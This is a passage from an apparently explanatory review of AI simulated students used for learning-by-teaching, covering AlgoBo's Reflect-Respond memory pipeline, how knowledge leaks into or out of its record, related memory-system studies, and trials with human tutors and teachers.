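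For a tutee with a misconception, it also matters which wrong option it chooses. A tutee that believed the false lesson should choose hashing when asked how binary search works, and the swapped code when asked for the pointer updates. Jin and colleagues report only whether answers were correct, so the 13 wrong answers after the false lesson could be the errors AlgoBo was taught, other errors, or requests for an explanation. The question on running time didn't include the false belief as an option.

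Simulated students can miss as many questions as real students do without making realistic mistakes. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared the most common wrong answer among simulated students with the most common one among real students. Depending on the model, the two answers matched on about 31% to 47% of questions, only modestly better than chance.

The conversations were also short, with three tutor statements in each and at most six before a quiz. They provide little evidence about drift over a full lesson, when the record has grown and the tutor has asked many questions. A tutee could also do badly on a quiz and still reveal the same knowledge when a tutor asked it to write a program.

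### Later tests

Jin and colleagues did not give the quiz to an ordinary prompted GPT-4, so they can't show how much the pipeline lowered the scores. An, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a rough comparison in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*. They prompted three models from different companies to play students at five levels, from near-expert to severely lacking, and gave them 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. The models scored between 96.8% and 100% at every level. The pipeline is therefore probably the reason AlgoBo scored low when its record held little or nothing.

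But those prompts described a general level of knowledge, and a more specific prompt may work better. An and colleagues cite an earlier result for Generative Students, whose predicted answers were correct 85.2% of the time on concepts the profile listed as mastered and 11.0% of the time on concepts it listed as confused. The fairest comparison would be between AlgoBo and a model given AlgoBo's exact record in an ordinary system prompt, with both taking the same quiz.

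In An and colleagues' own method, a program chooses the simulated student's answer, and the language model only writes an explanation to match. The program gives the student a probability of having mastered each piece of knowledge, then draws at random to decide whether the student gets a question right. If not, the piece that failed determines the wrong option where possible. For example, in a question about the cost of petrol, failing to convert units leads to one wrong equation, and failing to translate the sentence into algebra leads to another.

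With this method, scores rose from 44.1% for the weakest student to 85.2% for the strongest. The model's extra knowledge can't raise the score, but these students answered at a single point in time, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can learn from a tutor.

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) reports the closest later test of a stored knowledge state. Its simulated student has a record that marks each skill a problem needs as mastered, not mastered or subject to a misconception, such as the belief that "twice as many" means two more. After each message from the tutor, one call to the model revises the record and another uses it to answer, much as in the Reflect and Respond steps. The questions are maths word problems with no list of answers to choose from.

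Ambati and colleagues tried five kinds of feedback on each of 40 cases, half with a missing skill and half with a misconception. Relevant feedback changed the relevant skill in the record in all 40 cases, while an instruction to try again, irrelevant information, feedback on another skill and the bare answer never changed it. When the tutor gave the answer, the student got 82.5% of the problems right immediately, but only 7.5% when it tried again from the same record without the answer. AlgoBo's quiz had no comparable check for whether a tutee had learned a method or was repeating what it had heard.

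The researchers then removed the conversation and tested the records on 300 new problems that needed the same skills. Accuracy was 5.0% with the original records and 67.7% with the records revised after relevant feedback. None of the 40 records changed after irrelevant feedback, which is the evidence for persistence. The researchers therefore reused the original answers for that condition, so its 5.0% score is not separate evidence.

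This student also held wrong beliefs better than AlgoBo did. With a misconception in its record, it solved only 10.0% of the new problems, compared with 65.3% after relevant feedback. It may have held them better because its record, unlike AlgoBo's, labels misconceptions as such, and because the word problems have no correct option to recognise. It may also have helped that the researchers had discarded any misconception that the model did not follow in earlier checks. They did not test whether a tutor could teach the student something false.

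The student's answers did not always follow the record, either. A language model judged 270 first replies to problems that each involved two to four difficulties. When a reply reached a step that involved an assigned difficulty, it was consistent with the record 63.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% in the 40 feedback cases, where each problem involved only one difficulty. A stored state may therefore be harder to enforce when a problem involves several gaps or misconceptions at once.

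This student ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. Nobody seems to have published results from repeating AlgoBo's quiz on a model from 2025 or 2026. A newer model might follow a false record more faithfully, or it might be better at recognizing the correct option, so the old scores don't reliably predict its score.

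## Inspection of prompts and logs: where each step lets knowledge in or loses it

AlgoBo gave quiz answers that its record didn't support, but a score doesn't show which of the four calls let in the extra knowledge. Jin and colleagues published the prompt for each call and a log of how one record changed over six messages from a tutor. Readers can use these to trace several ways that knowledge enters the record without being taught, or disappears from it after being taught.

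The paper prints eight of the 19 worked examples, two for each call, translated from Korean. The other 11 may address some of the problems described here. A prompt shows what the model is free to do, but neither a prompt nor a single log can show how often the model does it.

### Extract: claims without a speaker

The instruction for Extract is to pick out "important information and code" from the last three messages. It does not limit this to the tutor's messages or the lesson topic.

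In the worked example about where a loop should start, the tutor only states the rule, but the output also contains a corrected copy of the tutee's loop. Nobody in the conversation wrote the correction. A student who understood the rule could probably make this small change. But the example shows the model that it may apply a lesson as well as record it, and GPT-4 can apply a lesson much better than a beginner can. If a tutor explained in words when "low" moves, Extract could return the rule with a finished line of code, and AlgoBo could then write a step that nobody had shown it.

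That last step is an inference from the design. The failure may be uncommon, since the tutor supplied all the code in the published log, and a participant in a later trial complained that AlgoBo could not turn explanations into code.

Knowledge can also enter the record through AlgoBo's own replies. Extract needs these replies to interpret corrections, but it outputs only a sentence or piece of code, without noting who wrote it. Suppose AlgoBo mentions in a reply that "high" also moves, although no entry covers this. On the next turn that reply is still in the window, and Extract can pick it out as important information. Update then adds it to the record, where it looks exactly like something the tutor taught, so comparing AlgoBo's replies with its record afterwards won't reveal the leak.

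The published log can't show whether this happened, because it lists only the tutor's messages. Jin and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in the quiz by switching off the Reflect step, so that AlgoBo would not store what it read in the questions. The step stays on in ordinary lessons, so a tutor who asks whether "low" moves to the middle or to the position after it may add either option to what AlgoBo stores.

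Memory systems for chatbots also extract, update and retrieve, and they often confuse the two speakers. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on long simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, the user answers about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. The researchers also had the assistant mention false details that the user never confirmed. On the shorter of two sets of conversations, the five systems whose extraction they could measure stored 19% to 55% of these details. The system that stored the fewest also missed about 85% of what it should have extracted, so its low rate came partly from storing very little.

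Those conversations ran to about 160,000 tokens per user, whereas AlgoBo's window holds three messages, so the percentages don't predict AlgoBo's error rate. They do suggest that the route through the tutee's own replies is a practical risk.

A designer could let Extract read all three messages but return only claims the tutor made, each with a quotation from the tutor's message. Ordinary code could then check that the quotation appears in that message. But this would lose some real teaching. If AlgoBo asks whether "low" moves to the position after the middle and the tutor answers "Yes", the tutor has confirmed a rule without stating it. An exception for confirmations would keep that rule, but it would also allow leaks again, because a tutor who is still learning may say yes to anything plausible.

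### Update: what the log records

The Update instructions don't mention contradictions. The log shows what GPT-4 did when a tutor taught AlgoBo three false things about binary search and then three true ones. The record began with one fact, that binary search repeatedly halves the list.

| Tutor's message | Change to the record |
|---|---|
| Binary search uses hashing to go straight to a value (false) | Claim added |
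| Code with the pointer updates swapped (false) | Code added |
| The worst-case running time is N² (false) | Claim added |
| The method is efficient when the data are in order and any position takes constant time to reach | Claim added |
| Correct code, with a remark that the range halves | Correct code added beside the swapped code; the claim about efficiency merged with the original fact about halving |
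| The running time is log N because the range halves | N² replaced by log N; hashing claim deleted |

Update deleted the hashing claim even though the tutor's last message was about running time and did not mention hashing. The log prints deleted text in red, so the claim still appears in the final record, although AlgoBo no longer held it. AlgoBo then answered all nine binary search questions correctly, which required ignoring the swapped code but not the deleted hashing claim.

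The tutor sees a misconception disappear without anyone correcting it. The pipeline is supposed to prevent this kind of self-correction, but here it happened inside the record. A good student might notice that a search that goes straight to a value would not need log N steps, but a beginner probably would not.

The swapped code remained, which left AlgoBo with two incompatible rules for moving the pointers. GPT-4 may have failed to detect the conflict because the two pieces of code use different variable names. The printed examples for Update suggest another reason. In one, the new item is correct code with no explanation, and the output keeps the old faulty code next to it. In the other, the new item also explains what the "if" statement does, and the output rewrites the faulty line. A tutor may therefore have to explain the mistake, not just paste in a correct program, to get it corrected.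 That would suit learning by teaching. The log is consistent with this explanation, since the tutor's remark about halving did not explain how the pointers move.

The rewriting example also shows how a correction can remove something that was right. The old line returned the position once the program had found the value. The rewritten line has the right "if" but no longer returns anything, although a separate entry contains the complete loop.

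In the log, Update also lost part of a correct lesson. The tutor explained the running time by saying that the range halves at each step, but the new entry contains only the result. Another entry still describes the halving, but doesn't connect it to the running time. The instruction to keep the record as short as possible probably encourages such cuts. These cuts are damaging in a tutee because the reason is often what the tutor had to work out, and AlgoBo can't repeat or question a reason it hasn't stored.

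Other systems have similar trouble. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes merged memories that contain conflicts because the agent misjudged which item should take priority. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly condense records of past tasks into lessons for later use. The same records produced different memories depending on the order and grouping of the updates, and agents that kept the raw records did about as well. GPT-4's age is therefore unlikely to fully explain what happened in AlgoBo's log.

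Missed updates seem to be more common than false ones. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, all six systems made a false change in fewer than 2% of the cases that called for an update. But five of them missed more than half of the changes, mainly because they had never stored the fact that needed changing. AlgoBo has an advantage here, because an instructor writes its initial misconceptions into the record and Update always receives the whole record.

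One remedy is to forbid deletion. Mem0's *memory evaluation*, a documentation page for one of the systems in those tests, describes an extraction step that only adds facts. It also records a time for each memory, which the system uses in retrieval. In AlgoBo, this would have kept the hashing claim in place until a tutor dealt with it. But it would also keep every misconception the tutor had corrected, and Retrieve would have to choose between conflicting entries. The most recent entry is a reasonable guess at AlgoBo's current belief, but real students sometimes go back to an old one.

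A narrower rule would let Update change only the entry that the tutor's claim addresses. The program could compare the record before and after the call and undo any other change. In the log, this rule would have allowed the correction from N² to log N and blocked the deletion of the hashing claim. A message that corrected two mistakes would need two passes, which takes longer. The model would also still have to identify which entry a claim addresses.

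### One telling is enough

Each of the six messages in the log changed the record immediately, including the false ones. Jin and colleagues wanted to simulate "gradual learning curves", and they presented AlgoBo as a second-year high-school student to match its slow learning. In the pipeline, however, AlgoBo lacks a rule until someone states it, and then has it in full. Its learning may look gradual over a lesson with many rules, but no single rule requires a second explanation, an example or any practice.

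A vague explanation may therefore work as well as a good one, as long as Extract can pull a usable sentence from it. The first AlgoBo had the same weakness when it accepted a poor answer about sorting and moved on. The classifier that assesses some of the tutor's answers affects only AlgoBo's questions, and the published design has no step that rejects an entry because the explanation was poor.

AlgoBo forgets only when Update merges or drops an entry. What it forgets depends on how GPT-4 shortens the record, not on how long ago the tutor taught something or how often AlgoBo has used it.

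A designer could make learning less certain. If each telling has a probability p of taking hold, the chance that AlgoBo has learned a rule after n tellings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The published pipeline comes close to p = 1. With p = 0.5, half of the rules would need a second explanation, and one in eight would still be missing after three. But a clear explanation would sometimes fail by chance, and the tutor might wrongly conclude it was bad. Making p depend on the quality of the explanation would be fairer, but a model would have to make another judgement, and a model that already understands binary search may find a poor explanation clear.

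### Retrieve: knowledge that AlgoBo has but cannot use

The Retrieve step can't add knowledge, but it can fail to return knowledge that is in the record. Jin and colleagues examined the inputs and outputs of the Respond step after the irrelevant talk and found that AlgoBo was retrieving entries about the algorithm that it had missed in the first quiz. Their explanation is a guess, but the change they observed means that AlgoBo's access to one fact can depend on unrelated facts in the record.

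Retrieve returns the positions of at most three entries, which could also make AlgoBo seem forgetful, though no published log shows this. Suppose a tutor has taught binary search in six separate entries and then asks for the whole program. AlgoBo receives at most three of the six, and a slightly different question might retrieve a different three. The limit applies to the number of entries, regardless of how much each contains. After the merge in the log, a single entry held two facts, and a complete program can also occupy one entry. How Update divides knowledge into entries therefore affects how easily AlgoBo can use it.

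Contradictory entries can also make AlgoBo's replies inconsistent. When the record contains both versions of the pointer updates, Retrieve may return either or both, and the printed instructions include no rule for choosing. AlgoBo could then move the pointers correctly in one reply and wrongly in the next, even though its record had not changed. In a transcript, the tutee would seem to have learned something and then lost it.

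The final record in the log contains only two facts and two pieces of code. While the record is this short, a designer could save a call by leaving out Retrieve and passing everything to Compose. But AlgoBo might then recite the whole record in answer to a simple question. Its fixed request for an explanation would also need a new trigger, because it currently depends on Retrieve finding nothing relevant.

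### Compose: additions and omissions

Jin and colleagues describe AlgoBo's reply as a combination of retrieved knowledge only, but the instruction for Compose is to paraphrase that knowledge to fit the conversation, and it doesn't forbid additions. If the tutor has asked a direct question and the retrieved entry only partly answers it, the best-fitting reply completes the answer, and GPT-4 can supply the rest from its own knowledge, as it probably did in the quiz. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* describes a comparable fault in agents, which may fill important gaps in their starting memory with their own assumptions.

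Compose can also remove an admission of ignorance, as it does in one of its worked examples. The statement to paraphrase contains two false claims about merge sort, followed by "I'm not sure how to implement it in code." The example reply repeats both claims but omits the admission, so the tutor sees the misconceptions without learning that the student is unsure about the implementation. In the other printed example, the admission survives as a comment in an unfinished program. The examples therefore show the model both behaviours, and the instruction to be concise favours leaving the admission out.

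The easiest fix is to put an extra line in the prompt telling the model to add nothing and to keep every admission of ignorance, but this would work only if the model followed the instruction. Hiding most of the conversation from Compose would remove some of the cues that lead to a fuller answer, though the replies would fit the conversation less well.

A separate call could compare the finished reply with the record, as some later systems do. If AlgoBo's calls all took equally long, this check would add seven or eight seconds to the wait, and a rejected reply would need another Compose call and another check. The checking model also has knowledge of binary search, and it may accept a leaked conclusion as an obvious consequence of the entries.

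### Questions from outside the record

AlgoBo's questions in Mode-shifting bypass the record. For the final phase of the lesson, the prompt has GPT-4 introduce an algorithm or an everyday case "that the opponent may not have heard of". The opponent here is the tutor, so the tutee is expected to know something the tutor may not.

Both printed examples comply. One is the question about hashing as a faster alternative to linear search. In the other, a tutee is learning about depth-first search, which follows one path through a network as far as it goes before trying another. The tutee mentions Polish notation, a way of writing sums with the operator first, and adds that it probably uses a stack, as depth-first search does. AlgoBo presents hashing as hearsay ("They say"), which makes the question a little more believable, because a student can hear of a method without understanding it. But the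 tutee's record doesn't have to support either question.

On the next turn, Extract reads the question as one of its three messages and could store the outside knowledge in it, the claim that hashing finds a value instantly. AlgoBo could then use that claim to answer questions as well as to ask them. This is again an inference from the prompts.

The two aims conflict because a question that takes the tutor beyond the lesson usually requires knowledge from beyond the lesson, which a tutee limited to its record can't supply. *Primer* (2026), a framework for creating educational simulations, prioritises better questions. In one of its exercises, a student who has talked through a lesson with an AI mentor then teaches it to an AI character. The character's prompt directs the model to use the transcript of the mentor session as an "answer key" for steering the conversation and choosing what to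 be confused about. It also specifies that the character doesn't know about the session. This relies on the model to keep what it knows separate from what its character knows, which ordinary prompted tutees tend to fail to do.

If the question generator read the record, it could look for entries without a reason. After the last message in the log, for example, it might ask why the running time is log N. Such questions would show no new knowledge and would make the tutor explain more, but they could never introduce a comparison with hashing. To keep such comparisons, a designer could label the questions so that Extract ignored them. But Extract would still have to record the tutor's answer, and an answer such as "No, because that needs extra memory" makes no sense without the question.

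### Why a stored error is worse than a bad reply

Once the Reflect step stores a mistake, every later call to Retrieve can access it, whereas a mistake in a reply soon drops out of the three-message window. In the log, the swapped code entered the record with the tutor's second message and was still there four messages later, after the tutor had shown the correct version.

Even a small risk therefore adds up. Suppose the Reflect step has a probability q of putting a fault into the record on each turn, that these faults are independent, and that nothing removes them. The chance of a clean record after n turns is then

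(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each turn has a 5% chance of adding a fault to the record (q = 5%), the record has a 36% chance of staying clean for 20 turns and a 64% chance of containing at least one fault by then. The chance of staying clean would be 82% if q were 1%, and 12% if q were 10%. These rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured q for AlgoBo.

The assumptions matter because faults probably cluster. A confusing tutor is likely to cause several in one lesson, so more lessons have a clean record at the same average fault rate. Update may also delete a fault by accident, as it did with the hashing claim, and a faulty entry does no harm in a reply that doesn't use it.

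Faults can also lead to further faults. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an analysis of how agents condense their memories, predicts that errors grow faster than the number of rewrites when a system can't recover the original text, partly because a stored mistake affects what the system retrieves for its next summary. The mechanism is not quite the same in AlgoBo, because Update receives the whole record without relying on Retrieve. But AlgoBo may elaborate on a faulty entry in a reply, and Extract may then store the elaboration as a new item.

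The tutor can't easily notice any of this because AlgoBo's record is hidden. In Betty's Brain, a child could see a wrong arrow on the map and redraw it. Jin and colleagues suggest showing tutors the knowledge state so that they can follow AlgoBo's progress, which would also help them find stored errors. But tutors who could read the misconception would no longer have to diagnose it from AlgoBo's answers, which is part of the exercise.

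Newer simulated students still depend on stored states. *AgentSchool* (2026) describes students whose memories, knowledge structures and misconceptions change over a series of simulated lessons. An error that lasts from one lesson to the next has more time to distort the student's responses than an error in AlgoBo, whose lessons lasted less than an hour.

### Recording where each entry came from

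Several of these faults are hard to detect or undo because an entry in AlgoBo's record is only a piece of text. A fuller entry could keep its source and its history. The last message in the log might produce this one, in which the message and entry numbers are invented:

```json
{
  "claim": "The running time of binary search is O(log N).",
  "source": "tutor, message 6",
  "quotation": "because the search range is reduced by half",
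  "replaces": "entry 3"
}
```

The program could reject any entry whose source was the tutee, which would keep leaked replies out of the record. The quotation would preserve the reason that the Update step cut. If the program archived entry 3 instead of erasing it, an instructor could undo a bad merge. *What to Keep, What to Forget* favours this kind of reversible memory because a system that keeps raw copies can recover a detail it dropped earlier.

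A merged entry would need several sources, so merging would no longer keep the record short. Update would also have more fields to fill in and could get any of them wrong. A correct source proves only that the tutor wrote the quoted words. Someone would still have to judge whether those words justify the claim, especially when Extract has turned an explanation into code.

In a lesson of only a few dozen messages, a designer could go further by keeping all the tutor's messages and rebuilding the record from them on every turn. A faulty rewrite of the record would then last for one turn unless the model repeated it. But rereading the messages would take more computation, and AlgoBo's knowledge could change between turns just because the model interpreted the same messages differently.

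## Trials with people: what a limited tutee changes for those who use it

After the quiz tests, Jin and colleagues ran a trial in which 40 people taught AlgoBo binary search. The Reflect-Respond pipeline controlled AlgoBo for all 40, so the trial can't show what the pipeline changes. It tested two features that the researchers added to the pipeline.

### Forty tutors and one pipeline

The participants could read short Python programs, and the researchers turned away applicants who seemed to have mastered binary search. Each participant read a lesson, solved an exercise and then taught AlgoBo for about 40 minutes. AlgoBo always started from the same record, which held no facts, only the outline of a program without the lines that move the pointers. Participants had to check whether AlgoBo understood the method, help it write code that passed a set of tests, and then discuss binary search with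 it in depth.

Twenty randomly chosen participants taught AlgoBo with the pipeline alone. The other 20 also had Mode-shifting, which makes AlgoBo ask "why" and "how" questions at intervals, and Teaching Helper, which comments on how the participant teaches. If a participant keeps giving AlgoBo orders, for example, Teaching Helper shows a red box and blocks the send button until the participant chooses another approach.

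Two of the researchers labelled all 1,210 messages and counted those that built new knowledge. These made up 3.5% of the problem-solving conversation with the pipeline alone and 8.4% with the added features (p = 0.03), a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The count includes both the tutor's and AlgoBo's messages because the researchers regard the two as building knowledge together. The table breaks the percentages down by kind of message. The totals for the discussion phase are sums of the published averages.

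| Share of messages | Problem-solving, pipeline alone | Problem-solving, with added features | Discussion, pipeline alone | Discussion, with added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought-provoking questions | 1.8% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 35.1% |
| Elaboration | 1.7% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Sense-making | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| All knowledge-building | 3.5% | 8.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

Thought-provoking questions account for about four-fifths of the rise during problem-solving, and Mode-shifting is designed to make AlgoBo ask them. The headline result therefore mainly shows that the feature worked as designed. Elaboration, where a tutor explains something beyond the lesson, made up the same share of messages in both groups.

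The same share can still mean more explaining, because conversations averaged 43 messages with the added features and 17 without. Multiplying the averages suggests that problem-solving contained about one message of elaboration or sense-making per session with the features, and about one such message every five sessions without them. This estimate is rough. The averages add up to the headline figures, but some of the spreads printed beside them are impossible, because a share of messages can't vary if its average is zero.

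In the discussion phase, about half of the messages in each group built knowledge. Asking people to discuss the subject in depth seems to have done most of what Mode-shifting was meant to do, at least once the code was finished.

Jin and colleagues did not test participants' learning before and after the trial, because they assumed that a single session would not improve performance significantly. Tutors with the added features were more inclined to say that they had discovered new knowledge (4.95 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.25), but they did not rate their own teaching any higher. These tutors had both features together, so the effects of each can't be separated. In their comments, participants gave most of the credit to the questions.

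### A tutee with little knowledge can still seem able

Tutors rated how far they agreed that they perceived AlgoBo as a student struggling with binary search. The average was 3.15 out of 7 with the pipeline alone and 4.60 with the added features. The first rating is below the midpoint of the scale, although AlgoBo's record at the start lacked the central step of the algorithm. Both groups taught a tutee with the same starting knowledge, so the difference most likely came from the questions AlgoBo asked, since a student who keeps asking why seems to understand less than one who accepts each instruction and writes the code.

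The low rating doesn't prove leakage, because the tutors may have seen AlgoBo as a quick student rather than one who already knew the answers. They mostly agreed that it had solved the problems because of their help (5.25), and quick learning would fit a pipeline in which hearing a rule once is enough to learn it. Many of the 15 novices in the earlier study found the prompt-only AlgoBo too competent, but Jin and colleagues published no comparable rating from them, so we can't tell whether the pipeline improved that impression.

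The tutors also had complaints. One said that AlgoBo asked repetitive questions and could not turn an explanation into code. Another said that when asked for its opinion, it asked a question of its own, which made it hard to teach by questioning. Many mentioned the wait of about 30 seconds for a reply. If AlgoBo wrote half the messages, a 43-message conversation included more than ten minutes of waiting.

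Tutees other than AlgoBo also repeat themselves. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026), ten university students explained English words and idioms to GPT-4o, which was prompted to act as a beginner. Several students said it kept asking the same questions and they could predict the next one. The researchers suspect this happened because the temperature was set to zero and the prompt did not stress adapting to the students' answers. A tutee with a small record is also likely to repeat itself because there is little it is allowed to say.

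### TeachTune: teachers watch simulated students

In TeachTune, the version of the pipeline for testing tutoring chatbots, the teacher only watches. The program generates a conversation between a simulated student and the teacher's chatbot, three exchanges at a time, so the teacher can look for places where the chatbot responds badly.

For this purpose, Jin and colleagues turned the pipeline's knowledge state into a checklist of curriculum items, each either acquired or not, and had the Reflect step tick off items as the chatbot teaches them. The checklist is easier to inspect than AlgoBo's free text, and the teacher can open it beside any message. But it can't represent a half-understood idea, and the textbook items in the tests included no misconceptions.

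The other change is Interpret, a step that runs once before the conversation and writes an overview of the student's traits, which the teacher can edit. The teacher sets the traits by rating 12 statements about confidence in one's academic ability, interest in learning, academic stress and commitment to staying in school. A simulated student with low motivation might reply, "Boring. Can I learn something else?" The traits stay fixed throughout the conversation, whereas a real student's motivation can change with good teaching.

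Ten science teachers checked whether simulated students with nine different profiles behaved as configured. The students were learning how matter changes between solid, liquid and gas, a topic divided into six items of knowledge. For each student, the teachers read an interview with six quiz questions and a lesson with 12 messages from an artificial tutor, and they could also chat with the student. Without seeing the settings, they then guessed which items the student had known at the start and how strongly it had each trait.

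The teachers misjudged 7% of the knowledge items on average, with a median of 5% across the profiles. Random guessing would have given an error of 50%. On the traits, the median error was 1.3 points on a scale with a range of 12. These are good results for setting a starting level, but they provide little evidence about drift, because the teachers judged what each student knew at the beginning and did not check whether its knowledge kept pace with the lesson.

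The two largest errors, both about 22%, show how a student's personality can mislead teachers about what it knows. One student knew all six items but had little confidence or interest, and the teachers underestimated its knowledge. The other knew half of the items but was very confident, and they overestimated its knowledge. AlgoBo's ratings may reflect the same effect. People who teach or observe a simulated student judge its knowledge partly by its manner, so their impressions are a poor measure of competence leakage.

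Jin and colleagues also tried the pipeline without Interpret, giving the model the raw trait scores. The teachers' guesses became more accurate, with a mean knowledge error of 4.4%, but largely because the students tended to state their settings, as in "I have a low motivation". Teachers found these students significantly less believable. Even with Interpret, a student with no knowledge and no motivation stayed exactly at its assigned level but answered "I do not know" again and again. Some teachers gave it the lowest mark for natural behaviour and others the highest, since unmotivated pupils do give such answers.

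In a second study, 30 teachers each spent up to an hour designing a chatbot on the same subject. Ten could test it only by chatting with it or sending it single messages. Another ten could also watch simulated students whose knowledge they had set, a setup close to the original Reflect-Respond pipeline. The last ten could set the students' traits as well.

| What the teachers could use | Different student profiles considered, on average |
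|---|---|
| Their own messages only | 2.2 |
| Students with adjustable knowledge | 2.9 |
| Students with adjustable knowledge and traits | 4.9 |

Only the last group considered significantly more profiles than the others. The teachers reported these profiles themselves, and each profile combined knowledge and traits, so the measure favoured the group whose screen included questions about traits. That group also reported less physical effort and time pressure than the group with adjustable knowledge alone. Two experts then rated the finished chatbots and found no significant difference in quality among the three groups. Jin and colleagues suggest that the teachers noticed more problems but needed help fixing them. No pupils used the chatbots, so the study doesn't show whether any of this improved teaching.

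### Does an over-competent tutee harm its tutor?

Song and colleagues worry that people who teach a tutee that is too capable will stop explaining and checking. But a leak could also help the tutor. If AlgoBo explains the pointer updates unprompted, a tutor who was unsure about them can learn from the explanation. The tutor may then do better on a test of facts while getting less practice at explaining or finding mistakes.

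The results of *Learning-by-Teaching with ChatGPT* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) are consistent with such a trade-off. In the study, 41 university students who knew some C++ watched three videos about the eight queens puzzle, which is to find ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The usual program places queens one at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. Twenty students then taught GPT-4 to write the program, and 21 wrote it themselves. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to act as a student seeking help. They did not try to improve its accuracy, since they expected any mistakes to give the students something to teach.

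| Measure | Taught GPT-4 | Wrote their own program |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (of 15, adjusted for earlier scores) | 11.86 | 10.53 |
| Clarity of pseudocode (of 5, adjusted) | 4.13 | 3.17 |
| Readability of pseudocode (of 5, adjusted) | 2.95 | 2.83 |
| Correctness of pseudocode (of 5, adjusted) | 3.79 | 3.82 |
| Programs submitted for checking | 1.95 | 2.90 |

Participants wrote the pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language, in a test after the session. Those who had taught GPT-4 knew more about the puzzle and wrote clearer outlines, but their outlines were no more correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 tended to produce correct code, so its tutors had fewer bugs to find. The lower number of submissions fits this explanation. The researchers recommend a weaker model as the tutee because it would make more mistakes.

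The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did not analyse the conversations, so they can't say how often GPT-4 supplied something its tutor had not taught, or whether the higher knowledge scores came from explaining or from reading GPT-4's replies. No group taught a tutee with limited knowledge. Before adjusting for earlier scores, the researchers checked whether those scores predicted later ones equally well in both groups. They report that the data passed this check with F = 6.27, but with 41 students that value would normally mean failure. The unadjusted knowledge scores, 11.90 and 10.76, do differ in the same direction as the adjusted ones.

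*Chrysalis* compares teaching a model with being taught by one. The 36 participants were taking advanced university courses in machine learning or artificial intelligence. Each spent at least 25 minutes teaching GPT-4o one course topic and then at least 25 minutes learning another from it, with the topics swapped for half of the group. In the teaching session, GPT-4o's system prompt stated that it knew nothing about the topic and should answer only from what the instructor had provided. AlgoBo's Respond step follows nearly the same rule, but in *Chrysalis* the rule was only an instruction in the prompt.

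Participants wrote more when they taught, with a median of 26 words per message against 9 when GPT-4o taught them, and about twice as many words per conversation. This is some evidence that people keep explaining to a tutee without an enforced knowledge level, at least within half an hour. However, a classifier found that participants who were teaching admitted the limits of their understanding, or showed openness to correction, in 10% of messages, compared with 24% for those who were learning. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is more acceptable in a learner. An agreeable tutee that never exposed a gap in the tutor's explanation would have the same effect, but the study had only one kind of tutee and so could not test this.

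Participants showed no significant preference between the two sessions. The final quiz was too easy to reveal differences in learning, since the median score was 10 out of 10 for both topics. Everyone taught first, so tiredness or a better memory of the second session could have influenced the ratings. The researchers noticed one conversation in which the tutee abandoned its role, but they did not count smaller leaks.

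In a third trial, described in *LLMs Protégés*, Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025) deliberately gave a small open model a misconception by telling it that the running time of every algorithm grows in proportion to the size of its input. They invited a class of first-year economics and management students to find out what it had misunderstood. Of the 75 students in the analysis, 67 did not take part, three tried without success and five found a genuine error. Between two exams graded from 1 to 6, these five improved by 0.72 points more than those who had not taken part.

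The five volunteers who succeeded at the difficult task might have improved anyway, and the teacher who graded the exams knew who they were. Kucharavy and colleagues argue against self-selection because the students who tried and failed did not improve noticeably, but there were only three of them, too few to support the argument. In interviews, some of the unsuccessful students said they had assumed that a chatbot knew the course better than they did, so looking for mistakes was futile. Song and colleagues fear this attitude, and here students held it towards a model with a planted error. Limiting a tutee's knowledge may do little for tutors who don't believe it is limited.

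### What a trial would have to hold constant

None of these trials compares a steady tutee with a drifting one. To isolate that difference, a researcher could randomly assign learners to two versions of AlgoBo built on the same model, with the same character and starting knowledge. One would answer through the pipeline, and the other would have its starting knowledge only in a system prompt. Both would ask the same kinds of question at the same intervals, because questions alone seemed to change how tutors saw the tutee in the 40-person trial. The researcher would also have to fix the teaching time and delay the faster version's replies, or tutors using the slower pipeline would have less time to teach.

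The two versions might leak equally, and a null result would then provide no evidence about drift. The researcher should therefore measure leakage during each session. At set points, a program could copy the conversation and ask the same test question in the copy, where the tutor can't see it. For the pipeline version, the program would also have to switch off the Reflect step in the copy, as Jin and colleagues did in the quiz.

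A third group could separate the harm of a leak from the help it provides. These tutors would teach the steady version but also receive written notes with the explanations that the drifting version tends to give away. If they learned more than the other steady group, the leaked information would be useful in itself. If they also learned more than the drifting group, it would probably be because they had to explain the material to a tutee that still needed it.

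The main outcome should be what tutors can do without the tutee. Before the lesson and straight afterwards, tutors could be tested on writing the code, finding a bug and explaining why the list must be in order. Adak and colleagues found especially little evidence on transfer and delayed retention in research on tutoring with language models, so the trial should also include a new kind of problem and a later test. Uchida and colleagues tested vocabulary after three and seven days and reported better retention for words their students had taught to GPT-4o, but the study had only ten students and no drifting tutee for comparison. To test the concern about unquestioning tutors, the trial could have both versions of the tutee propose the same faulty line of code near the end. Tutors who had come to trust a drifting tutee should miss the error more often.

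Such a trial would need far more people than the ones above. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d².

With 20 people in each group, as in the AlgoBo trial, the difference would have to be about 0.89 to be detected reliably, which is larger than Kobayashi's estimate for the whole benefit of teaching someone face to face. His estimates for face-to-face teaching and for video or written explanations differed by 0.36. Detecting a difference of that size between a steady tutee and a drifting one would take about 120 people in each group.

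## Comparative experiments: reminders, monitors, predicted states and retrained models

A stored record is one way to keep a tutee at its level. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the most common method is still to write the knowledge level into the prompt. The simplest remedy for drift is then to repeat that prompt during the conversation.

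### Repeating the persona

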